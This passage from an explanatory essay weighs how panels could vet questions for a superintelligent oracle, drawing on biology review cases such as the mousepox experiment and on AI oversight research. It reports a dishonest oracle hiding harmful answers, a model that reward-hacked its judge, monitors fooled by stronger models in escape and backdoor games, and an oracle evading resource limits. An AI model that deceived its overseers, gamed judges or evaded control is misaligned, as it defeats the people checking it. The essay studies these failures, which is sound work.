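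Operators must also avoid repeating a question whose answer was erased. If they put it to a second oracle, the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. A bank regulator whose urgent forecast was erased would be strongly tempted to ask again, so the safeguard depends partly on the regulator's self-control.

People can still misuse a true answer, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor from their safety argument. If someone asks which day a city's electricity reserves will be lowest, the panel has to estimate who is likely to obtain the forecast and what they will do with it.

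## What reviewers of biology experiments foresaw

Nobody has yet had to vet questions for a superintelligent oracle. The closest human precedent is the review of biology experiments, in which committees of scientists read a proposal, estimate what the experiment might produce, and approve or refuse it. One of the best-known surprises in this kind of review came from research on pest control.

### The mousepox experiment

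Ronald Jackson of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Ian Ramshaw of the Australian National University wanted to control wild mice by making them infertile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, a teaching resource, describes their plan. Mice would catch a mild case of mousepox from a modified virus, and their immune response would also attack their eggs.

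This worked well enough in some strains of mice but not in those with more natural resistance to the disease, so the team altered the virus again to strengthen the immune response. Jackson and Ramshaw understood the new virus might suppress the immune system and kill the mice, but they believed their inherited resistance would protect them.

They were wrong about this. *Expression of mouse interleukin-4 by a recombinant ectromelia virus* (Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues, 2001) reported high mortality among genetically resistant mice and "significant mortality" among recently immunized resistant mice. The alteration had suppressed the defenses that normally clear the virus, including those that immunization prepares.

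Later accounts disagree about what percentage of the mice died. According to the Federation of American Scientists, all ten mice in the experimental sample died, as did more than 60 percent of the vaccinated mice. *Dual-use decision making* reports that 100 percent of the vaccinated mice and 60 percent of the genetically resistant ones died. The original paper's abstract gives no percentages, only the words "high" and "significant". Any of these versions would alarm a reviewer, but it is awkward that people cite the field's standard precedent with incompatible figures.

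The result worried people because mousepox is related to smallpox, and someone might try to make a human virus that vaccines could not stop. The researchers consulted the Australian Department of Defence before publishing, according to *scientists accidentally make more lethal mousepox virus*, a web post by VAB about the BBC's report. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that the Australian government thought it safer to publish because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without considering that the result could be much more dangerous.

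Critics thought the information could only endanger society. Other experts thought the paper had helped defenders, since it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs. Both sides accepted the experiment's findings but disagreed about who would use them, so even knowing the full result did not settle how much harm to expect.

### Whether anyone could have predicted the result

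The virologist John Oxford told the BBC that he would not have expected it. He said that unpredictable events are rare but inevitable, which is why researchers monitor such experiments closely and do them in isolated laboratories.

Müllbacher and Lobigs, who worked at the same institution as some of the mousepox team, disagreed. They argued in 2001 that the result was predictable from earlier experiments with related viruses, some of which members of the team had done themselves. Lewis and colleagues report that Müllbacher and Lobigs thought nobody should have attempted the work.

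At least part of the evidence was already in print. Sharma, Ramsay and colleagues had reported in *Interleukin-4 mediates down regulation of antiviral cytokine expression and cytotoxic T-lymphocyte responses* (1996) that the same immune protein made infection with a different poxvirus worse. Two of the paper's five authors, Ramshaw and Alistair Ramsay, later worked on the mousepox study. The earlier finding gave reason to expect a worse infection, but little reason to expect one that would kill immunized animals. As with the attack on HAWK, the kind of danger was easier to foresee than its strength.

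In *The mousepox experience* (2009), an interview in *EMBO Reports*, Jackson and Ramshaw said they had told the review committee in their application that a lethal infection was possible, but they "didn't think it would happen". The idea that somebody might misuse the work had "never even dawned" on them.

A dangerous result can get past reviewers in different ways. The relevant knowledge may not have existed, so nobody could have known. Someone who could have given a warning may never have been asked. Or the reviewers may have seen the possibility and judged it unlikely. People often describe the case simply as a surprise, which does not distinguish between these explanations.

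The mousepox experiment probably involved more than one of these failures. The researchers foresaw that the virus might kill mice but thought it unlikely. If Müllbacher and Lobigs are right, nearby colleagues could have told them it was more likely than they thought. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted how badly immunized mice would fare. Misuse doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, since plenty of people could have thought of it but the researchers apparently did not.

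The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Consulting more specialists can help the committee find a danger it has missed, but only if one of them knows about it. If the committee has already heard about the danger, it needs a better estimate of its probability or harm.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests that the harm may have been the bigger omission. Suppose a committee gives the lethal result a 1 percent chance. If its members think only about laboratory mice, the expected harm is tiny and they should approve the experiment. Now suppose they also consider a 1 in 10,000 chance that the result would lead to an attack that kills 10 million people. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 0.0001 × 10,000,000, or 10 deaths, and the decision looks much harder, even though the lethal result is no more likely. A question panel could also predict an oracle's answer fairly well but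 overlook one of its uses.

### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias makes it hard to judge from the mousepox case how much reviewers can foresee.

Müllbacher and Lobigs made their argument after the mice had died. The 1996 paper already existed before the experiment, but hindsight makes it stand out from all the others on the immune system that a reviewer might have read. To judge how strong the warning was, we would need to know how many similar findings preceded experiments in which nothing dangerous happened.

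The researchers' recollections have a related weakness, since they gave the interview years later. Their application is better evidence because they wrote it before the result. But if half of all applications to alter a virus mention that the animals might die, a committee learns almost nothing from reading it again.

One bad outcome does not prove that the estimate was poor. Suppose a committee approves 20 independent experiments and correctly gives each a 5 percent chance of a dangerous result. The chance that at least one turns out dangerous is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, about 64 percent. If one does, approving it will look like a blunder, especially if someone finds the page where the committee noted the danger and dismissed it, but the members could not have made a better estimate with the information they had.

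It is also too easy for a committee to excuse an unwelcome result by calling it unforeseeable. A fairer test of foresight would give specialists old proposals with the results removed, most of them for experiments that ended harmlessly, and ask them to estimate the probability of a harmful result. Lewis and colleagues think that many information hazards were unpredictable, but that people could have anticipated others, perhaps including the one from the mousepox experiment.

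### Reviews that took place after the result

Reviewers would have needed much less foresight in the 2011 dispute over bird flu research. Laboratories led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had made H5N1 avian influenza transmissible between mammals. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus did not spread reliably from person to person. Anyone who knew what these experiments were testing could have seen why a positive result might be dangerous.

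The United States' National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had identified categories of worrying experiments years before the bird flu work. But nobody consulted the board about that work until the experiments were done and the researchers had submitted their papers to journals.

By then the board had only poor choices. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) recounts that it first recommended publishing the general finding and withholding the mutations responsible. In March 2012 its members learned that withholding the mutations would trigger export controls, and that they could not feasibly share the details only with people who needed them. They had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and they recommended publishing both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by a split vote.

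Reviewers who have seen a result can also overestimate its danger. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They published their findings without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed that this was responsible. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria that made the toxin, their tests indicated that existing antitoxins could neutralize it. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence had limited how many groups could work on a treatment, and argue that too much caution can make it harder to assess a risk.

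Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that journal editors and institutional biosafety committees are not capable of judging such research. Formal comparisons of risk and benefit do not solve this, because nobody can assign the numbers with confidence. For example, the benefits of basic research may take years to appear, and past accident rates may not reflect later improvements in safety. They still favor comparing risks and benefits, mainly because the discussion could lead to better experiments and safer procedures. A panel might benefit in the same way from trying to fill in the formula for expected harm, even if it had little faith in the total.

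### From "reasonably anticipated" to "achieves"

US rules have tried to define how much foresight researchers and reviewers must show. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) based oversight largely on what people could "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment. An outcome met this standard if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident it would happen, but the definition excluded outcomes that were "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

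The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced it. The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means research that involves a biological agent, "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, and disrupting the effectiveness of an immunization against it.

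A reviewer needs a different kind of knowledge to apply each of the three verbs. The reviewer can usually find out what an experiment seeks by reading the proposal, but must forecast whether it has a substantial risk of achieving something else. Nobody can know what it achieves until it has produced a result, so a project can pass an honest and competent review and become prohibited research three months later.

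A rule about what an experiment achieves applies even if the result had seemed improbable, so it covers cases that forecasts miss. The mousepox researchers were not trying to make a virus that killed immunized animals, and they thought a lethal infection unlikely. If other experts had agreed, a rule based only on aims and forecasts would have allowed the experiment, and would still not have applied once the mice died.

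The new policy differs from the 2024 policy less than its wording suggests. The 2024 policy also covered research that "does result" in a listed outcome, and one of its guiding principles was that research can produce unanticipated results. The main differences are in which organisms the rules cover and what happens to the research.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that brings research under the rules | A listed outcome that experts can "reasonably anticipate" | A "substantial risk" of a listed outcome |
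| Result that brings research under the rules | It "does result" in a listed outcome | It "achieves" a listed outcome |
| Organisms covered | Listed agents and toxins, and pathogens with pandemic potential | Any biological agent |
| Consequence | Work may continue if the funder approves a plan to reduce the risk | No federal funding |

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of research. A list is easier to apply, but it does not cover dangerous results from organisms that nobody thought to include.

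Reviewers still have to make forecasts under the new policy. Research that "could potentially result in" a listed outcome needs approval from an independent review body, which must check that the research will not become the prohibited kind. The policy defines "has the potential" almost exactly as the 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated", and again excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. It does not define "substantial risk".

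The exclusion is understandable, since almost any experiment with a pathogen could conceivably go wrong, and a committee that had to take every remote possibility seriously would approve very little. But the rules therefore allow one of the failures in the mousepox case, in which people see a danger and dismiss it as too improbable. They depend on somebody noticing if the improbable result occurs.

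### What happens when a dangerous result appears

Under the US Government's 2026 policy, researchers must keep evaluating their work after it starts. If it may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and, within 24 hours, notify the funding agency, the institution's review committee and a designated contact at the institution. The 2024 policy also required a halt and a report, but it allowed the work to resume with the funder's approval.

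The penalties also apply to unexpected results. A researcher who fails "to recognize and report unanticipated" dangerous research may lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy may therefore punish researchers for failing to understand a result they already have, though not for failing to predict it.

This demand is more reasonable, at least when the result is as obvious as a cage of dead mice. But a researcher studying how long a virus survives on plastic might record a slight increase in stability, which is on the list of outcomes, and not see its significance for months. The threat of losing five years of funding might make researchers more careful, or it might discourage them from looking too closely.

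Stopping an experiment also does not remove what people have learned from it. When the immunized mice died, the researchers knew that such a virus was possible. Similarly, a rule that held an oracle's unexpectedly dangerous answers for a second review would not make anyone who had read them forget them.

The policy is too new to have much of a track record. A July notice from the National Institutes of Health, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept projects already flagged on hold until the new procedures were ready. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the planned start date and reports warnings from infectious disease experts that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, a rule meant to prevent harm from research will increase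 the harm from outbreaks, which is harder to trace back to the reviewers who caused it.

### Missing figures on how often review works

To judge from biology how well a panel reviewing questions might do, we would want to know what share of dangerous experiments reviewers caught in advance. The 2026 policy replaces the rules for those earlier reviews, but it contains no figures on how often they caught such experiments.

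Ramsay, one of the mousepox researchers, told Physiology News that peer review already rejects most potentially dangerous or ethically dubious proposals for publicly funded research. Review did not stop his own experiment. He has worked in three countries and may well be right about most proposals, but this is his impression and isn't based on a count.

It is hard to count how often reviewers failed or succeeded in foreseeing danger. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, some of the failures were never recorded. Successes are hard to count because when a committee refuses an experiment, nobody finds out whether it would have been dangerous. A panel that refused questions to an oracle would have the same trouble learning whether its refusals were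 correct.

The new policy may produce some useful data. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into one of the dangerous categories, and the independent review body may audit up to 25 percent of the negative statements each year. Suppose researchers file 10,000 negative statements and 20 are wrong. A random audit of 2,500 would include about five of the wrong ones, enough to roughly estimate the total if the auditors recognized all five.

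But auditors who read the same proposal may share the researcher's blind spots. If neither the auditors nor the researcher thinks of a dangerous outcome, the audit will record the researcher's statement as correct. Measuring foresight would require comparing the forecasts with what the experiments produced, including the many experiments that worried nobody.

### How far the comparison goes

Biology reviewers have two large advantages over a question panel. They are the researchers' peers, and they have records of similar experiments.

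Reviewers of biology experiments are the researchers' peers, so they could often have designed the experiment themselves and can usually understand its result. The rule about what research "achieves" depends on reviewers understanding the result. It would have worked for mousepox, because any biologist can tell that an immunized mouse has died, but it would not have helped the tenth-century panel, whose members could not tell what an air conditioner was for.

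A record of one surprising result helps reviewers watch for others like it. After the mousepox paper and several other alarming studies, US advisers drew up lists of experiments that deserved extra attention, and disrupting an immunization is now one of the seven outcomes in federal policy. A reviewer who reads a proposal like Jackson and Ramshaw's today knows to ask whether the experiment could have that outcome.

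Such warnings can come without a precedent. The 2026 policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, a danger that scientists identified by reasoning alone, since nobody has made one. A panel could sometimes identify dangers in an oracle's possible answers the same way, but only where people already understand the subject well enough to reason about it.

An experiment's result also comes about differently from an oracle's answer. Jackson and Ramshaw altered a virus and observed what it did, whereas an oracle may search for the plan that scores best. The rate at which ordinary experiments turn out badly could therefore make an oracle look safer than it is.

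The panel has one advantage over reviewers of biology experiments, which is that an answer is only text. The mousepox team had a dangerous virus in the laboratory as soon as the experiment succeeded, while someone who receives a design for a virus still has to make it. US policy treats designing an agent and making one differently for a similar reason. It does not generally prohibit purely computational research, even if the research produces designs for new biological agents, but its rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create an agent that would meet the policy's definitions. This leaves time to review a design again before anyone makes the agent, provided that the design stays with people who would submit it for review.

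The first panel to review an oracle's questions would have no record of earlier answers to consult. It could start one by writing down its forecast for each question and later noting what happened. But the early questions would probably be modest, and being right about a hundred bridge designs would teach the panel little about what to expect from a cure for cancer.

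## Whether more reviewers, or the oracle itself, can close the gap

The easiest way to strengthen a panel is to add members. A larger panel covers more subjects, and one member may notice what another missed. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a more precise argument for large panels in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that a question is either safe or dangerous, that each panel member independently has the same probability *p* of judging it correctly, and that the majority decides. A majority of nine members is right if at least five of them are, which has the probability

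$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

If each member of a panel is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Condorcet showed that if each member is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows.

By the same arithmetic, a larger panel is less accurate when its members are usually wrong. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority on a panel of nine is right about 27 percent of the time, and the majority on a panel of 101 about 2 percent.

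Informed people can do worse than a coin toss when their knowledge misleads them. Specialists reviewing the 3SUM question would probably have guessed wrong, and Admiral Leahy's knowledge of chemical explosives made him confident that the atomic bomb would fail. A majority vote of nine experts like Leahy would have been more likely to be wrong than Leahy alone, and the experts could not have known that this was a question on which to distrust the majority.

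### Errors that reviewers share

The theorem also assumes that members make their mistakes independently. People who trained in the same field and read the same journals often make the same ones. Suppose that each of *n* reviewers estimates a question's expected harm, that their errors have variance *s*², and that the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then

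$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but does not change the first. If the reviewers' errors are independent, nine reviewers leave 11 percent of one reviewer's variance. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.6, nine reviewers leave 64 percent, about as much as one and a half independent reviewers would, and a million would still leave 60 percent.

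Nobody has measured *r* for a question panel, and 0.6 may be too pessimistic. Spiro (2026) reports in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, nine reviewers would leave 29 percent of the variance, a large improvement. But the judgments of specialists with similar training, considering something outside everyone's experience, may well be more correlated than those of forecasters.

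The nine-tenths vote from the 2012 article does not solve this problem, because it makes the panel refuse more questions, safe ones included, without adding to what its members know. A panel of nine would have to be unanimous, since eight out of nine is only 89 percent. If each member independently has a 40 percent chance of judging a dangerous question correctly, a majority vote would let it through 73 percent of the time and a unanimous vote only 1 percent. But if each member has a 70 percent chance of judging a safe question correctly, that question would pass 90 percent of the time under majority rule and only 4 percent under unanimity.

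Requiring nine-tenths of a panel to approve a question does little about a danger that hardly anyone can see. If each member of a panel of nine has an independent 1 percent chance of noticing the danger, and otherwise votes yes, the question passes unanimously 91 percent of the time. Adding members improves the odds that somebody notices, but that person may not be able to stop the question. One objector can block it on a panel of nine, while a panel of 100 needs eleven.

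### A mistake that most forecasters of AI shared

Forecasts of AI progress are a useful test of whether forecasters make the same errors, because a panel has to make a similar forecast when it estimates what an oracle might be able to answer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

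Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but he expected AI to score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

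If these groups had made independent mistakes, some of their forecasts would probably have been too fast and others too slow, and the average might have been close. Instead, a panel of superforecasters, researchers and members of the public would have agreed on a forecast that was too slow. Todd attributes part of his own error to the fact that it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Other forecasters had the same evidence and may have made the same compromise.

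The leaders of AI companies mostly erred slightly in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. According to Todd, anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, was also among the more accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

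Adding company leaders to the panel would therefore have improved its average, because their errors would have offset some of the other members' errors. But in 2025 a panel would have had good reason to discount the views of people who were selling AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw how much AI would achieve in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", and a vote would not have helped it prevail, because few people shared it.

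This record covers one subject over a short period, and many of the errors have the same cause, which is that AI improved faster than the forecasters expected. Most of them did correctly expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

### Adding AI reviewers

AI reviewers would be cheaper than human ones, and they now forecast about as well as skilled people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth. AI reviewers might help a panel estimate *P(u | a)*, the probability that people will put an answer to a particular use.

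A larger group does not always forecast better, though. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The professionals beat a team of all 274 AI forecasters by 12.08 points.

Developers can also test AI reviewers in a way that is impossible with people. Hindustan Times describes companies that wipe an AI forecaster's memory, give it old data, and see how it would have predicted events that have since happened. Developers could similarly give AI reviewers old research proposals without showing them the results, a test that biology committees have never had. This works only if the model did not learn the results in training. Spiro asked three models about 568 past events and flagged 27 percent of the questions because the models probably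 already knew the outcomes.

Spiro's main finding was that the three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made very similar mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the variance formula, averaging all three would leave 85 percent of the error variance of a single model. Removing the suspect questions made almost no difference.

These were older models, but newer ones may be more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

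A panel of copies of one model is worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations from 0.66 to 0.97 within such panels on one test. Estimates of a panel's accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation were off by less than 1.

### Asking the oracle about its own answer

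Additional reviewers, whether human or AI, still have to guess what the oracle will answer, but the oracle does not. The 2012 article suggests adding a clause to each question that tells the oracle not to answer if the answer would be very disruptive. The oracle would work out its answer and estimate what would happen if people received it before deciding whether to reply.

Much depends on what the oracle counts as disruptive. If it tried to prevent every large change, it would withhold some of its most valuable answers, such as a cure for cancer, which would upend hospitals, drug companies and pension funds. If it counted only deaths, it would release a cure that left every patient sterile.

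A refusal also reveals information. If someone asked for a faster way to recover a HAWK key and the oracle invoked the clause, everyone would suspect that a dangerous method existed. The oracle could make refusals less revealing by also refusing some harmless questions at random. Suppose that one question in 100 has a disruptive answer, and the oracle refuses that question and nine of the other 99. Only one refusal in ten would then involve a disruptive answer, but users would lose nine harmless answers for every disruptive one withheld.

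Instead of letting the oracle decide, the panel could ask it to preview the consequences, an option Bostrom discusses for AI systems that carry out commands. But the machine will mention a disastrous detail only if it suspects that people would mind, and if it tries to do what people want, it will already have dropped any plan it knows they would hate. According to *Superintelligence 15*, previews are therefore useful only when the machine isn't sure how people would feel.

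The clause and the preview therefore both require the oracle to share the panel's idea of harm, and Yudkowsky objected to trusting oracles for warnings on the same ground. They also require the oracle to be honest. Suppose a panel is 90 percent sure that its oracle is honest. An honest oracle's answer would be harmful 1 percent of the time, and the oracle would always say when it was. A dishonest oracle's answer would be harmful half the time, and the oracle would always call it safe. Before asking, the panel should put the chance of a harmful answer at 5.9 percent. If the oracle then calls its answer safe, the chance falls only to about 5 percent, because nearly all the risk came from the possibility that the oracle is lying.

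If the panel has good independent evidence that the oracle is honest, it could learn a great deal from the oracle's answers, even if the oracle doesn't share the panel's idea of harm. The oracle could predict the answer to "What share of patients would still be able to have children five years after this treatment?" without caring about infertility. The panel could keep a list of such questions about deaths, fertility, soil and the reactions of other countries, and ask them before anyone sees the plan. Each needs only a number or a short reply, so the panel could learn about the plan's effects without learning how to carry it out.

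The list would omit harms that nobody had thought of. To find those, the panel could ask the oracle how likely its members would be to regret their approval after ten years. An honest oracle could answer this too, if it can predict people well. Its prediction would miss damage that the members never discovered, and a plan that changed what people care about might leave them with no regrets. Even so, these replies would contain information about the actual answer that a larger panel could not supply by itself.

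### Debate before a human judge

A panel that doubts its oracle's honesty could have other AI systems look for faults in the oracle's answers. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know much less than either system decides which answer is right. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

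Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. In the basic version, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Initial accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from guessing partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to hold a false belief about the general topic.

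In another test, a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements while the participant asked it questions. Accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, no real change, but participants became more confident. The adviser had to defend the false statement in half the sessions, so this did not test an honest oracle. But it suggests that a panel could feel better informed after questioning a dishonest oracle, even if it wasn't.

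When the researchers took a vote among participants who had read the same kind of debate, group accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, and giving confident people more weight raised it to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve participants' accuracy, which was 63.0 percent beforehand and 62.2 percent afterward. A panel that uses debate should perhaps vote before its members talk.

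Even at the best of these figures, the judges are wrong about a third of the time. Debaters can also win by style rather than substance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that devices such as jargon and padding shifted 369 people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them.

### When the debaters are much more capable than the judge

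For a superintelligent oracle, what matters most is how well judges do as the gap between them and the debaters widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from four games in which one AI model oversees another. It measures general ability in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games out of 11. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a weak trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next.

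| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest rate, but a judge could score 50 percent by tossing a coin. Engels and colleagues expect all four rates to fall further as the gap grows. More encouragingly, on a test of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If this pattern held, improving the judges would be worthwhile even against very strong debaters, but the models in these games were far from superintelligent.

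Some gap in knowledge between critic and judge is necessary, because a critic who knows no more than the judge has nothing to add. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one AI model solve programming and logic problems, a critic assess each solution, and a weaker model judge it. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this and made no difference.

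Too large a gap may also be a problem. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's score as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. They suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate. But their human judges benefited, even though they presumably faced the widest gap. People and small language models differ in more than ability, so it is hard to say what these results imply for wider gaps.

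The format can make up for some of a judge's weakness. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure in which two AI advisers try to settle their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better with the cooperative procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse.

AI systems trained on a judge's verdicts can learn what fools the judge, which makes judging them harder. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The trained model's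 accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded the model using the correct answers. A still weaker judge was fooled sooner, but a further round of debate compensated for this. The researchers had to limit the critic's length, because an unrestricted critic won almost every time by writing more.

The judge in that experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help. Panel members could not have devised a superintelligent oracle's plan for curing cancer, and might not be able to follow the arguments about it. The debaters in the experiments also had a definite statement or solution to argue about, whereas a question panel has only the question. Debaters less capable than the oracle may be no better than the panel at foreseeing its answer. Debaters as capable as the oracle can work out the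 answer themselves and argue about its dangers, but then they are oracles too, so the panel must decide whether it is safe to listen to them. For example, a debater who warned that an answer would let people forge signatures might have to explain how.

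## What reviewers can know before a question is asked

A panel can establish a good deal about an oracle's answer without being able to foresee it. Before anyone asks for a better bulldozer, the panel can find out how earlier bulldozers have hurt people, limit the reply to 20 pages, and decide which engineers will read it. In the 2012 forum thread *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one contributor listed six things that affect whether an oracle is safe to use: the question, the oracle's design, its goals, its background knowledge, its containment, and what people do with its answers. The same question could therefore be safe in one setting and unsafe in another, and a panel can inspect much of the setting in advance.

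### What the panel can look up, decide or estimate

A subject's known hazards are the easiest thing for reviewers to look up. Toxicologists, for example, know how pesticides poison people and can recognize a question that touches on those dangers. But this knowledge covers only the dangers that somebody has already noticed.

The panel can be certain of an answer's form and maximum length because the operators can enforce both. Software can cut an answer off after 500 words, or reject anything except a number from 0 to 100. A short answer leaves less room for persuasion and detailed instructions. The operators can also limit computing time, which would give the panel a rough idea of how many plans the oracle can compare. But a limit on resources needs careful wording. When someone in the forum thread suggested allowing the oracle 100 kilowatt-hours of energy per question, another contributor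 replied that it could use that energy to create a new entity, which would do the work and bring back the answer.

The panel can also decide who will see the answer, at least at first. A forecast that a bank will fail has very different effects if only a few central bank officials see it than if it is on the evening news. But restricting access only works if the people with access keep the answer secret, so the panel should find out how well they have kept secrets before.

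Whether people can check an answer depends mostly on the type of question. They can check a forecast by waiting, and a bridge design by calculation. Some answers are harder to check even afterward. If an oracle chooses which research project to fund and the project succeeds, that doesn't show the oracle chose well, because another project might have succeeded too. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project, picked at random from the same list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. A hundred such comparisons would be informative, though a single one proves little.

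It is harder to predict whether people will be able to undo what they do with an answer. A city can take down new traffic lights far more easily than it can remove a new species of fish from a river.

Finally, the panel can find out how similar questions turned out. If there is no record, the panel can start one by asking questions whose answers people already know, as another contributor to the thread advised. The oracle would supposedly never know whether a question was a test or a real request. The panel would catch an oracle that is often wrong this way, but it might miss a dishonest superintelligence, which could probably guess which answers people already know.

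The table applies these points to four questions. The bulldozer comes from the 2012 article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom.

| | Will there be a run on this bank next month? | Is this conjecture true, and what is the proof? | How can we build a better bulldozer? | What economic system should replace ours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Panic among depositors | Few, except near cryptography | Accidents, noise, pollution | Poverty, unrest, repression |
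| Form and length | "Yes" or "no" | A formal proof, perhaps very long | Drawings and instructions | Open-ended |
| Who will see it | Regulators, and depositors if it leaks | Mathematicians, then everyone | The manufacturer, then its rivals | Eventually the whole population |
| Can people check it? | Yes, after a month | Yes, by computer | Yes, with a prototype | Only by trying it for years |
| Can people undo it? | Not once a run has started | They can't unlearn the proof | Mostly, by scrapping the machines | Only with great difficulty |
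| Similar questions | Many past forecasts | Many theorems, nearly all harmless | Many earlier machines | A few revolutions and reforms, whose lessons people dispute |

A short answer can be more dangerous than a long one. One word could empty the bank, while the bulldozer design might run to hundreds of pages and is probably the safest of the four, because most faults would show up in a prototype. The question about an economic system does badly on nearly every point, so a panel could reject it, or ask for a much narrower one, without any idea of what the oracle would propose.

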